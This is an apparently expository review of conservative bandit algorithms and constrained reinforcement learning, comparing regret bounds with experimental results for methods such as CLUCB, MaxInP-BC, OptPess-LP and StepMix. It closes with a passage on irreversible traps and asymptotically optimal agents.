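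No company has an oracle, so the loss from certifying is real. But the distinction affects what a company should do, because better evidence can shorten the wait, as can doubling the allowed loss. Old records are an obvious source of evidence, although Kazerouni and colleagues caution that data collected under the baseline may determine the weights only for the kinds of option that the baseline chose.

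### Counting the money received

Garcelon and colleagues improved the evidence without collecting any more data. CLUCB estimates the weights, uses them to estimate what its past choices earned on average, and then subtracts an allowance for error. That allowance grows with the number of features. Yet the constraint concerns only the total, and the learner already has a record of the rewards it received. Their test adds up those rewards and subtracts an allowance for luck. After m exploratory rounds the allowance is

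σ√(2mL) + (2/3)L, where L = log(3m²/δ).

The allowance no longer depends on the number of features. The test still uses the estimated weights to predict the reward of the option that the learner is about to try, but that is only one round's reward rather than thousands. With noise of 1 and δ = 0.001, the allowance after 10,000 exploratory rounds is about 745. CLUCB's allowance, with B, D and λ equal to 1, can be as large as 900 with four features, 2,500 with 35 and 4,100 with 100. The learner must cover the allowance with savings before it can explore further, so a smaller allowance means fewer baseline rounds. The new test isn't always tighter, and Garcelon and colleagues don't claim that it is.

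They also changed what happens when the test rejects the most promising option. CLUCB returns to the baseline at that point, even if some other option would pass the test and teach the learner something. Their algorithm plays the most promising option among those that pass. They named it CLUCB2, which is unfortunately also the name that Kazerouni and colleagues gave to a different algorithm, a version of CLUCB for companies that don't know what their baseline earns. (For the values used above, that older algorithm's limit on baseline rounds is about 540 million, so not knowing the baseline's reward adds only about 15% to the bound.)

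To measure the effect of the two changes, Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 bandit problems with ten arms each and ran every algorithm 40 times on each problem, for 1 million rounds with α at 5%. They reported results for the problem where their algorithm had the smallest advantage. Counting received rewards reduced Conservative UCB's regret by 43%, and the new way of choosing options reduced it by 12%. Together, the changes reduced regret by more than 51%, bringing it much closer to that of the oracle version.

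A second set of problems had 30 options with 100 features each. The reduction was 38% in the least favorable of these problems, and nearly all of it came from the new way of choosing options. This is surprising because the new test should help most when there are many features. The size of the error allowance evidently does not reliably predict how much regret it causes in a particular problem.

They also used real data from Jester, a collection of joke ratings. They took 40 jokes that 19,181 people had all rated, and simulated a new user whose tastes matched those of a randomly chosen rater. The baseline was the tenth-best joke, α was 1% and the horizon was 100,000 rounds. Their algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB. The tastes came from real people, but the simulation generated the individual reactions, so the result doesn't cover users who get bored or change their minds.

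The theory shows almost none of this improvement. The new algorithm's proved regret bound has the same rate as CLUCB's. The factor of 114 in the upper bound on baseline rounds falls to about 48, ignoring logarithms, which would still leave around 200 million rounds in the example above. Garcelon and colleagues comment that "a worst-case argument may be misleading in the ranking of the algorithms". Someone who compared the two algorithms by their rates would conclude that they were equally good, even though the new one loses half as much.

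### A limit that applies only on set dates

Garcelon and colleagues also worked out what a company with a credit line would gain if the manager checked the limit only at fixed intervals. Their learner can then count income it has not yet earned. Before each trial, it checks whether playing the baseline in every remaining round would still meet the limit at the next checkpoint.

Suppose Zonlex checks every 1,000 rounds. The old page earns 0.5 a round, so the learner needs 450 by the first checkpoint. It could show new pages to the first 100 visitors, earn nothing from them, and still reach 450 by showing the old page to the other 900. Conservative UCB, whose limit applies in every round, would show new pages to only ten of those 100 visitors.

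The Jester simulation had checkpoints every 5%, 10% or 12% of the horizon, which is 5,000 to 12,000 rounds. The longer the interval, the closer the learner's regret came to that of the unconstrained algorithm. In a separate test with ten arms and 20,000 rounds, some extra regret remained even when the only checkpoint was at the end, because the learner still turned down trials it couldn't certify.

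The theorem for this version also has a point at which the extra regret disappears. With the values used for CLUCB above and a baseline that always earns 0.5, the proof needs checkpoints about 16 billion rounds apart, or one every 44,000 years at 1,000 visitors a day.

The improvement depends on knowing when the checks will happen. If they can come at any time, the learner must be ready for one in every round, and the original constraint applies in full. The improvement is also unavailable where an early loss can't be made up later.

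### When the feedback is only a preference

Certifying safety is even harder if the learner sees no rewards, only which of two items, such as two answers to a question, a person prefers. Deb and colleagues score each item by its probability of beating the best item available. The best item scores ½ because it would tie with itself, and no other item scores higher. Under their constraint, the total score of the better item shown in each round so far must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline's items would have scored.

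Deb and colleagues proved that reusing CLUCB's test, a natural first attempt, can fail permanently. In their example, two items are available in each round and the baseline always picks the worse one, so no choice can do worse than the baseline and every choice is safe. Even so, when the test's confidence sets are valid, it forces the learner back to the baseline in at least (1 − α)/2 of all rounds, or 47.5% when α is 5%, however long the learner runs. The regret grows in proportion to T, and all of it comes from having to certify that choices are safe.

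People's choice between two answers depends only on the difference in quality between them. If both answers were worse by the same amount, people would choose exactly as before. So no amount of comparison data can rule out that everything the learner has shown was of low quality, and CLUCB's test requires the learner to assume the worst.

Deb and colleagues' algorithm, MaxInP-BC, avoids this by working with differences throughout. It starts from the pair of promising items whose comparison would be most informative. From past comparisons it calculates c, the most that the pair's average quality could fall below the best item's. The better item of the pair therefore scores at least ½ − c/4. If the learner has saved enough to cover that worst case, it shows the pair. Otherwise it shows the baseline's item next to an informative partner. A pair that includes the baseline's item always satisfies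 the constraint, so the learner can keep learning even when it falls back on the baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of MaxInP-BC is at most

G(T) + ½·Δ·N_cons,

where Δ is now the largest gap in quality between the baseline's item and the best one. G(T) is the part due to learning, and N_cons limits the number of fallbacks. The definitions are

G(t) = 4·max{B/2, β(t)}·√(2dt·log(1 + 4L²t/(λd))),

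β(t) = (1/κ)·[½√(d·log(1 + 4L²(t − 1)/(λd)) + 2·log(1/δ)) + S√λ],

N_cons = the largest t for which 4αs·t < G(t).

L and S limit the size of the features and the weights, and B = 2LS is the largest possible difference in quality between two items. The worst item that the baseline might offer has score s. κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to a small change in quality when two items already differ in quality by B. If one item is much better, people nearly always choose it, so their choices carry little information about how much better it is.

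The inequality in the last line compares the learner's savings with its allowance for error. After t rounds the learner has saved at least αs·t, before subtracting an allowance of at most G(t)/4. The savings grow in proportion to t and the allowance only slightly faster than √t, so from some round on the savings are always larger than the allowance. N_cons is the last round before that. It doesn't depend on T, so the paper can call the cost of safety additive.

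### Seventeen billion fallbacks

The paper doesn't give a value for N_cons, but its formulas are enough to calculate one. One of its experiments used ten features and α = 0.05. Using those values, let L, S and λ be 1, let δ be 0.05, and let the baseline's item be worse than the best by at most 1. Then B is 2, κ is 0.105 and s is 0.269. This value of s means that the baseline's item would beat the best item at least 27% of the time. Solving 4αs·t = G(t) numerically gives N_cons ≈ 16.9 billion.

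The simplified version of the theorem hides much of this. It gives the number of fallbacks as order d²/(κ²α²s²), without constants or logarithms:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| d² | 100 |
| 1/κ² | 91 |
| 1/α² | 400 |
| 1/s² | 13.8 |
| Product of these four | 50 million |
| Constants and logarithms left out | 336 |
| N_cons | 16.9 billion |

The theorem therefore allows safety to add as much as 8.4 billion to the regret, but the regret cannot exceed 20,000 over the experiment's 10,000 rounds. The learning part of the bound is also vacuous, since G(10,000) is about 280,000.

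Considering only its own two terms, the theorem does imply Deb and colleagues' conclusion that the loss due to safety is "negligible" over long horizons. Under the same formulas, the learning term reaches 8.4 billion, equal to the safety term, at about 1.07 trillion rounds. The safety term becomes negligible only well beyond this crossover horizon. A service that collected a million comparisons a day would take about 2,900 years to reach the crossover.

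The proof can't rule out 17 billion fallbacks, but the algorithm may fall back fewer times. The word "negligible" relies on the same proof, so it applies only to horizons that no service will reach.

Other papers draw similar conclusions. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025) study a network of learners that share what they find, under a stricter constraint that must hold in every round. In a paragraph headed "Safety is cheap", they argue that cautious episodes add regret of order d·log(T)/N, where N is the number of learners, while learning adds regret that grows like √T.

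They also give an explicit limit on the number of cautious episodes. With the settings of their experiments (two features, 100 learners and α = 0.2), a baseline reward of 0.5 and no assumed gap between the baseline and the best option, the limit is about 2.8 million. But in the experiments, which lasted 20,000 rounds, the learners did move from mostly cautious choices to confident ones. The division by N is also optimistic, because only part of the error margin shrinks as learners join the network. With these settings that part is about 0.2% of the margin, so adding more learners would hardly change the 2.8 million.

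### What the experiments with preferences found

Deb and colleagues ran each of their algorithms for 10,000 rounds on 50 randomly generated problems. MaxInP-BC had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart. The unconstrained learner's total score dropped to 84% of the baseline's at one point and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. On average over the 50 problems, then, the unconstrained learner violated the constraint for about 1% of the experiment and satisfied it for the rest.

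MaxInP-BC was allowed to fall 5% below the baseline's score but was never more than 0.9% below it, so most of its allowance went unused. Garcelon and colleagues found the same over-caution in bandits with ordinary rewards.

The figure of 2.69 times the unconstrained regret comes from a second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, which doesn't assume that quality is a weighted sum of features. Its test was harder, with an allowed loss of 2% and 40 items to choose from. The unconstrained learner had a regret of 464.5, so the safe one had about 1,250, and safety added about 785. Playing only the baseline would have given a regret of about 3,090, so a company that had to respect the limit would still have been much better off with the safe learner than with no learning.

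BTIGW-BC matched or outperformed the unconstrained learner when the constraint was easier to satisfy, with an allowed loss of 5% or more, or with ten items instead of 40. This is probably because the baseline's item was better than about 90% of the others, so showing it early on was better than showing items almost at random.

The measured cost at 10,000 rounds ranged from below zero to an extra 169%, depending mainly on how strict the limit was. You can't tell these cases apart using a theorem that gives only a rate, or a bound of 8.4 billion.

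### Narrower margins, and no guarantee

These experiments didn't run the algorithms as the theorems describe them. The width β(t) determines how much uncertainty the learner assumes. Deb and colleagues multiplied it by 0.05 for MaxInP-BC and by 0.02 for the unconstrained learner. They chose each multiplier by testing a range of values on separate problems and keeping the one with the least regret. For the safe learner, they considered only values that satisfied the constraint. They say such multipliers "fall outside the theory", so the safety they report is an experimental finding.

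With the full width, the 10,000-round experiment would probably have ended before the learner could explore freely, which explains the smaller width. At full width, the learner's worst-case estimate for a new pair starts at the lowest possible value, so the pair gets no credit. When α is 5%, showing that pair uses 19 times as much budget as a fallback earns, so the learner can show a pair of its own choice in only one round out of 20. This continues until the width has shrunk enough for the data to raise the worst-case estimate. If the comparisons are spread evenly over the ten dimensions, a rough calculation puts that point at around 33,000 rounds for the full width and a few dozen rounds for a width one-twentieth as large.

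Narrower margins account for only part of the difference between proof and experiment. Putting the reduced width into the formula for N_cons still gives about 22 million fallbacks, 2,200 times the length of the experiment. The rest of the difference comes from the proof's other worst-case steps, as it did for CLUCB.

There is a good case for this kind of tuning. The theoretical width has to cover every problem that satisfies the assumptions, including ones that no company will ever meet, and the logistic formula behind κ is especially pessimistic when items differ widely in quality. If a learner passes its tests on fresh problems, there is some reason to think it will be safe on similar ones. MaxInP-BC passed every test that Deb and colleagues ran, across several values of α and several numbers of features.

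But they measured violations in those tests using the average of the 50 runs. One run could have broken the limit even if the average didn't, and a company gets only one run. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round of a given run. That guarantee was the reason for accepting the extra regret, and it no longer holds when the width is multiplied by 0.05.

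Practitioners sometimes can't use the settings that the theory prescribes, because those settings depend on facts they don't have. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns many related tasks at once. Two of its settings depend on properties of the unknown weights, so in practice Lin and Moothedath estimate those properties from the data.

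Their guarantee also requires a minimum amount of data, which depends on a constant C whose value they don't give. In the first of several stages, the learner collects √n rounds of data for each task, where n is the horizon. Their simulations use 100 tasks, 100 features and two underlying dimensions. With those settings and little noise, √n must exceed about 11.2C if the tasks depend equally on both dimensions, so the theorem covers only horizons longer than about 126C². If one dimension matters twice as much as the other, √n must exceed at least 1,024C, which raises the minimum horizon to at least a million times C². Without a value for C, nobody can tell whether a particular run meets the condition.

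To find out that a multiplier of 0.05 is safe and a smaller one is not, Deb and colleagues had to run learners that broke the limit. This harmed nobody because they ran them in a simulation, on problems where they knew every item's true score. A company that tuned the width on its own customers would expose them to the same failures. It therefore needs a simulator or records good enough to stand in for its customers, and the learner's safety then depends on how closely the substitute matches them.

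## What changes when an action affects what happens next?

In a bandit problem, every round starts from the same position. Zonlex can show the next visitor any page, whatever it showed the last one. But many decisions affect the options available later. A shop that orders too much stock this month starts next month with a full warehouse, and a car that drifts towards the edge of the road has fewer good options a second later. Reinforcement learning covers problems like these, where a learner's actions change the situation it faces next.

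The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. It receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The learner doesn't know these probabilities at the start. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. In the episodic version, the environment resets after every H steps.

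A constrained Markov decision process also attaches a cost to each step. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has to reach its destination quickly without crossing the middle of the road. The aim is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ,

where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected total reward and total cost of an episode under policy π, and τ is the limit. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so neither total can exceed H. Regret compares the learner with the best policy that meets the limit.

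The limit τ applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it. Researchers in this field use "zero constraint violation" to mean that every policy the learner uses has an expected cost of at most τ.

### When the baseline can't restore the budget at once

Conservative bandit algorithms rely on the baseline to rebuild the budget that lets them experiment. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can fail when actions change the state. The baseline gets its usual reward from the states it usually visits, but an experiment may leave the learner in a different state, and the baseline may do badly from there for a while.

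The main test is a textbook problem in which a manager decides each month how many items to order for a warehouse that holds six. The baseline restocks to four items and earns an average of 0.565 a month in the long run, against 0.603 for the best policy. The baseline's total reward can differ by up to 0.651 depending on the stock level when it takes over. If α is 5%, an ordinary month under the baseline adds only 0.028 to the budget, so a bad starting level can cancel 23 months of these additions.

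The learner has to allow for this when it checks whether an experiment is safe. Let g be a policy's long-run average reward per step, and let s be the largest difference that the starting state can make to its total reward. Over t steps, the policy's expected reward lies between

t·g − s and t·g + s.

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, uses a pessimistic estimate of the lower figure for each experiment and the higher figure for the baseline. It runs each policy for a phase of many steps and subtracts a new allowance for the starting state in every exploratory phase. The number of phases can grow like √T, which is one reason the theorem's limit on the number of baseline steps also grows like √T.

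In bandits, the regret that safety adds is bounded by a constant, or nearly so. When actions affect what happens next, it may grow as fast as the regret from learning, so safety can multiply the total regret however long the algorithm runs. Garcelon and colleagues still write that their algorithm meets the constraint "without compromising the learning performance", because regret remains of order √T.

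They also considered a constraint that would count a policy as safe if its long-run average, g, was high enough. They rejected this because g may be very far from what the policy earns in the steps it actually runs, so a learner could satisfy the constraint and still perform poorly.

In the warehouse test, which lasted 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 at first followed the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and experiments, and finally behaved like UCRL2, its unconstrained counterpart. It never broke the limit, while UCRL2 broke it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps when α was small. Each step is a month, so the test represents more than 5,800 years of ordering. The theorem's guarantee is even weaker. With seven stock levels, seven order sizes, α = 10% and δ = 5%, one term of its bound on the number of baseline steps is at least 980 million. As in the bandit experiments, the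 algorithm that Garcelon and colleagues ran was slightly different from the one in their theorem. They re-evaluated past policies with the latest data, which improves the check, but the proof no longer holds with this change.

If the environment resets after a fixed number of steps, most of the difficulty disappears. The baseline then starts every episode from its usual state, and the number of episodes in which the learner needs the baseline grows only logarithmically with the horizon. The version without resets also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out irreversible harm.

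### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

The limit in a constrained Markov decision process usually applies to each episode separately, so staying well under it in one episode doesn't allow a learner to exceed it in another. A learner plays a known safe policy to collect data that may show some other policy is also safe, not to build up an allowance for later episodes.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes trips of ten steps (H = 10) among ten locations (S = 10), with four possible moves at each (A = 4). It can earn up to 1 per step, and each bump into a shelf counts as a cost of 1. The manager allows an average of one bump per trip (τ = 1). The robot's existing route is the known safe policy, with an expected cost of half a bump per trip (c0 = 0.5). The safety margin is the gap between the limit and this expected cost, m = τ − c0 = 0.5.

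Liu and colleagues' algorithm for this situation is called OptPess-LP. It needs to know the safe policy and, in its basic form, that policy's expected cost. Before each of the K episodes it does the following:

1. It uses all earlier episodes to estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs for every combination of step, state and action.
2. It computes an error allowance for each combination, β = √(Z/N). N is the number of times it has tried that combination (or 1 if it never has), and Z = log(16S²AHK/δ).
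3. It raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β.
4. It raises each estimated reward by [1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/m]β.
5. It calculates the safe policy's expected cost with the raised costs. If the result is at least (τ + c0)/2, halfway between the policy's true cost and the limit, it plays the safe policy for the whole episode.
6. Otherwise it looks at all policies whose expected cost, with the raised costs, is at most τ. It plays the one with the highest raised reward, which it can find by linear programming.

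The factor HS in step 3 accounts for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The estimate for each of the S possible next states may be off by β, and ending up in a different state can change the remaining cost by up to H.

Raising the costs makes it harder to find the best policy, because that policy often uses up the whole cost allowance and then appears to break the limit. A blend of the best policy and the safe one can pass the test, but it earns less. Step 4 compensates by raising the rewards enough that some policy that passes looks at least as good as the best one really is. If the margin is small, the blend can contain only a little of the best policy, so the rewards have to rise further. For the robot, the multiplier in step 4 is 8,181.

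### A vacuous bound for 419 million trips

Liu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP never violates the constraint and has regret of

Õ( (H³/m)·√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/min{m, m²} ),

where the wavy line again means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Their comparison with other algorithms lists only the first term. A footnote explains that the comparison holds for K above some polynomial in S, A and H, and that it omits terms that don't depend on K.

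For the robot, the first term of the bound is 2,000 × √4,000 × √K, or about 126,000√K, and the second is 1.6 billion. The robot can't lose more than 10 per trip, so its regret after K trips is at most 10K. The sum of the two terms exceeds 10K until about 419 million trips, so the bound is vacuous until then. At one trip a minute, that is almost 800 years.

The omitted term is still as large as the first term at 160 million trips and doesn't fall to a tenth of it until 16 billion. If the existing route earns 1 less per trip than the best allowed policy, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot has broken even until about 19 billion trips.

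OptPess-LP never violates the constraint, but in exchange its regret bound is larger than that of OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that is optimistic about cost as well as reward. The main term of OptCMDP's regret bound is H²√(S³AK), or about 6,300√K for the robot. The main term for OptPess-LP is H/m = 20 times as large, so it needs 20² = 400 times as many trips for that term to guarantee the same average regret. OptCMDP's term stops being vacuous after 400,000 trips, and OptPess-LP's after 160 million. However, OptCMDP may break the limit, and the bound on its total violation has the same main term as its regret bound. After a million trips, that term allows 6.3 million bumps above the limit.

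These comparisons are between upper bounds, which may be loose by different amounts, and nobody measured the factor of 400. A later algorithm called DOPE also never violates the constraint, and its main term has S² instead of S³, which alone reduces the 160 million to 16 million.

But for OptPess-LP, much of the delay is in the algorithm itself, because it uses the same cautious allowances when it decides what to play. The safe route passes the test in step 5 only when raising the costs adds less than 0.25 to their total over the ten steps of a trip. Suppose the manager plans a billion trips, δ is 5% and the estimates are otherwise exact. If the route always passes through the same location at each step, the algorithm repeats it for about 568 million trips before it tries anything else. If the route is spread evenly over the ten locations, it would need 5.7 billion trips, so the run ends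 before the robot explores at all. Shortening this wait would take smaller allowances rather than a better proof, but the theorem would no longer cover them, as with Deb and colleagues' multipliers.

### A limit on the reward itself

Safety can reduce performance much less when the limit applies to the reward. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require each episode's expected reward to be at most κ below that of a known baseline. This is stricter than the usual conservative constraint, because a good episode can't make up for a bad one.

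The StepMix algorithm finds an optimistic policy, then constructs policies that follow the baseline for the first part of an episode and the optimistic policy for the rest. For example, the robot could take its usual route for seven steps and experiment in the last three, when less can go wrong. StepMix finds the earliest switch that is safe under pessimistic estimates, then mixes in as much of the policy that switches one step earlier as the limit permits. If even the baseline fails the pessimistic test, StepMix follows the baseline.

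With high probability, StepMix meets the limit in every episode and has regret of

Õ( √(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA·Δ0·(1/κ² + S/κ) ),

where Δ0 is the amount by which the best policy beats the baseline in an episode. Only the last term comes from the safety requirement, and it doesn't grow with K.

The difference arises because a policy that is better for the robot's owner is now also safer. The best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it satisfies the limit with κ to spare. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the learner can play the optimistic policy without correction. With a separate cost, the best policy may be exactly at the limit. OptPess-LP must then keep correcting for raised costs however much data it has, so the margin appears in the main term of its bound.

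For the robot, let κ be 0.5 and Δ0 be 1. The three terms are then 200√K, 400,000 and 960,000. StepMix's bound stops being vacuous after about 144,000 trips. Its guaranteed break-even point is about 1.6 million trips, or three years at one trip a minute, compared with 19 billion trips, or 36,000 years, for OptPess-LP. StepMix's crossover horizon, where the fixed safety term, 960,000, equals the sum of the other two, is about 7.8 million trips.

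Li and colleagues call the added term near-optimal because it resembles a lower bound for an easier version of the problem. Their comparison table includes only the 1/κ² part of the term, which is 160,000 here, and leaves out the S/κ part, which is 800,000. The safety term in the lower bound is about 53,000, again ignoring constant factors.

Their experiments used small random environments. In one with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix converged to the best policy without ever violating the limit, while an unconstrained algorithm violated it in early episodes. In another, with four states and two actions, they compared StepMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP by treating lost reward as a cost. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline, but it explored inefficiently and ended with much higher regret than StepMix. OptPess-LP stayed on the baseline for the whole run. This is unsurprising,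 because its formula implies that with a margin of 0.5 it would need hundreds of thousands of episodes to leave the baseline, even in an environment of this size.

A company may have records of an old policy without knowing exactly what the policy was. Li and colleagues proved that StepMix can learn a baseline from enough such records. If the old policy beats the robot's limit by 0.5, the formula requires about 64 million recorded trips. In their own small environment, the learner performed about as well with 5,000 to 8,000 records as it did with a known baseline.

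### If nobody knows a safe policy

Without a known safe policy, a learner may have to break the cost limit to find out which policies stay within it. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only the knowledge that some policy has an expected cost of c0. It raises the penalty on cost when the estimated cost is too high, and it uses a stricter limit than the real one until its estimates improve. Liu and colleagues proved that its total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs.

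The constant is of order

C″·(H − τ) + H²√(S³A·C″), where C″ = H⁴S³A/m²,

if we leave out logarithms. For the robot, C″ is 160 million and the whole expression is about 1.5 billion bumps above the limit. The worst possible policy exceeds the limit by 9 bumps a trip, so this guarantee is vacuous for the first 169 million trips.

Another weakness of this guarantee is that safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, because it adds up the amounts by which episodes are above or below the limit. If the limit is one bump per trip, a robot that averages two bumps on one trip and none on the next has no total violation. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, object that harm doesn't average out, and mention automated anesthesia as a case where a few severe breaches may be irreversible. They add up only the excesses, a measure they call strong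 violation.

The FlexDOME algorithm also tightens the limit at first. After t episodes, the extra margin is proportional to t^(−1/6), ignoring logarithmic factors. It shrinks slowly enough to cover the learner's remaining errors once the early episodes are over. Total strong violation is then Õ(1), which is "near-constant" rather than constant because the Õ notation omits powers of log T, where T is the total number of episodes.

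Tightening the limit by a margin of ε can reduce an episode's reward by up to εH/m, which is 20ε for the robot. Because the margin shrinks only like t^(−1/6), its sum over T episodes grows like T^(5/6), and so does the bound on FlexDOME's regret. The bound on average regret therefore falls like T^(−1/6). Halving it takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times for a √T algorithm, and a tenfold reduction takes a million times as many, compared with a hundred. Zuo and colleagues write that adjusting how fast the margin and the other settings shrink would not be enough to reach √T within their framework.

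The hidden constant is also large. The proof assumes the worst possible violation in each of the early episodes, when the margin may be too wide for any policy to satisfy. This period lasts on the order of (H³C_B)³ episodes, where C_B is another constant that depends on the size of the problem. For trips of ten steps, the factor H⁹ alone is a billion.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME in random environments with 20 states, five actions and five steps. Its violation stayed near zero, while the violations of two competing algorithms kept growing. With a fixed limit, its regret was slightly higher than that of the better competitor. But they multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because it was too conservative, so the experiment doesn't show how much regret the full margin would have caused.

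Knowing a safe policy still matters in the latest work. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study learners that must balance several goals. Their algorithms never violate the constraints if a strictly safe policy is known, even when its costs must be estimated. If no such policy is known, the learner must first find one, and the guarantee allows a constant amount of violation. The researchers suggest that a safe policy, such as a cautious rule-based controller for a car, is often available in practice.

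Safety constraints can also make learning easier. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies limits that apply to every step. Such limits rule out some actions, which may be the ones with unpredictable results. For instance, if the robot may not cross a busy aisle, it no longer has to learn how long the crossing takes on average. When the total reward of every safe policy is free of randomness, the regret of the paper's algorithm grows only like a power of log K instead of √K. The learner still has to find out which actions are unsafe, and the paper proves that this makes some regret unavoidable. The algorithm may also break the limit while it learns, by a total that grows like √K in the worst case.

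### A regret of 15,382 out of 15,552

All the environments so far had few enough states to count. A learner that receives camera images has to learn a compact description of them before it can estimate anything. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost limit to this problem. Its algorithm, MFRLC, has bounds of order K^(3/4) on both regret and violation of the limit.

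The test task for MFRLC works like a combination lock. The learner sees noisy images and earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses "forward" at every step of the episode. With eight steps and three actions, a learner that acts at random succeeds on average once in 6,561 episodes. MFRLC's cumulative regret was about 15,382 over 15,552 episodes. Since the best policy earns 1 per episode, MFRLC collected about 170, or 1.1% of the possible reward.

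The experiment doesn't show that the safety limit caused this large regret. Moving forward doesn't count toward the limit in this task, so the limit doesn't forbid anything that the best policy does. MFRLC was also allowed to violate the limit while learning, and Liu and colleagues did not report a run of the same algorithm without the limit. Most of the regret comes from the time it takes to find a single rewarding sequence and learn from it.

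The figure covers every deployed episode, including the whole burn-in. The same runs look very different by another measure in the paper, the average per episode in an algorithm's best batch of 48 episodes. MFRLC earned 0.692 by that measure, the highest of the five algorithms tested. A learner that earns almost nothing for most of a run and then improves will have a good best batch and a very low total. Which figure matters depends on whether the owner had to bear the losses along the way.

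The total leaves out some of the experience. For each deployed episode of eight steps, the algorithm as described collects 16 further samples by following its previous policy for part of an episode and then acting at random, and regret and violation don't include these. Collecting them in a simulator only uses computing time, but a robot collecting them in a real warehouse could bump into shelves. The figure itself also calls for caution. Liu and colleagues give a standard error of 942, but with five runs, a mean of 15,382 and a maximum of 15,552, the standard error can't exceed 170.

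Liu and colleagues don't use the theorem to interpret the run, and it wouldn't help, because they replaced one part of the algorithm with a practical substitute that the proof doesn't cover. Even without that change, the bound would be vacuous until about 10²⁸ episodes with the experiment's settings and a safety margin of 1. The experiments show how quickly the difficulty can grow with episode length. With six steps, MFRLC came close to the best possible reward, but with twelve, its best batch averaged only 0.021.

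### Burn-in without a safety constraint

An unconstrained learner also has to explore an unknown environment, so safety can't account for all of these delays. The StepMix bound can be used to separate the delay due to safety from the delay due to exploration. Without the safety requirement, only its first two terms remain. For the robot, these are 200√K + 400,000, which is vacuous until about 44,000 trips. The safety requirement raises that threshold to 144,000 trips, a little more than three times as many.

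Even the 44,000 comes mostly from the method of proof. No unconstrained algorithm can improve on the rate √(H³SAK) in the worst case, apart from constants, and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can be achieved without the burn-in, except for logarithmic factors. The remaining formula, 200√K, becomes informative when K reaches HSA, which is 400 for the robot. HSA is the number of combinations of step, location and move, so the robot needs about one trip per combination before the guarantee is informative.

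The table gives the same figure for each method, with H = 10, S = 10, A = 4 and a margin of 0.5. For OptCMDP and DOPE, it uses only the main term of the bound, so their full bounds may give longer times.

| Method | Safety requirement | Trips until the bound is no longer vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' algorithm | None | 400 |
| StepMix without its constraint | None | 44,000 |
| StepMix | Reward close to the baseline's in every episode | 144,000 |
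| OptCMDP | Cost limit, with violations | 400,000 |
| DOPE | Cost limit, no violations | 16 million |
| OptPess-LP | Cost limit, no violations | 419 million |

Including constants and logarithms would raise all of these numbers by different amounts, so neighbouring rows could swap order. The first and last rows differ by a factor of a million, although both bounds grow like √K. Some of that difference arises because theorists have spent longer refining the analysis of unconstrained learning. The improvement from OptPess-LP to DOPE suggests that bounds for constrained learning can still be tightened considerably.

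## What does a long-run guarantee say when a mistake cannot be undone?

The warehouse robot starts every trip from the same place, however badly the last one went. Suppose instead that one move takes it down a stairwell and nobody can retrieve it. The bottom of the stairwell is a trap, a state in which the robot loses reward in every later round whatever it does. Its regret then grows in proportion to T, so a single mistake rules out a guarantee of order √T.

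In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses two tiny environments to show that no learner can reliably avoid traps without help. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 each round, and action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. The learner must choose in the first round, before it has any evidence about which environment it is in. If it picks at random, its expected regret over *T* rounds is about *T*/2 in either environment.

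Regret bounds therefore usually assume that the learner can recover. Some theorists assume that it can always return to any state, and others reset it after each episode. Another approach compares the learner only with the best policy from its current state, so a robot at the bottom of the stairwell accumulates no further regret. Kosoy points out that, in broad enough classes of environments, algorithms designed to do well by this measure eventually enter every trap they encounter.

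A learner that explores less and less often can still be almost certain to end up in a trap. Suppose it explores in √T of its T rounds, and each exploratory round has a 0.1% chance of ending in a trap. Over 1 million rounds, it explores 1,000 times and has a 37% chance of avoiding a trap. Over 100 million rounds, it explores in only 0.01% of rounds instead of 0.1%, but that is 10,000 times in total, and its chance of avoiding a trap is about 1 in 22,000.

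### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general result. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best still available from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard because nothing better is available. The standard is therefore weaker than sublinear regret, which compares the agent's reward with the best that was possible from the start.

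Even so, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that, after some point, the agent has no more recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

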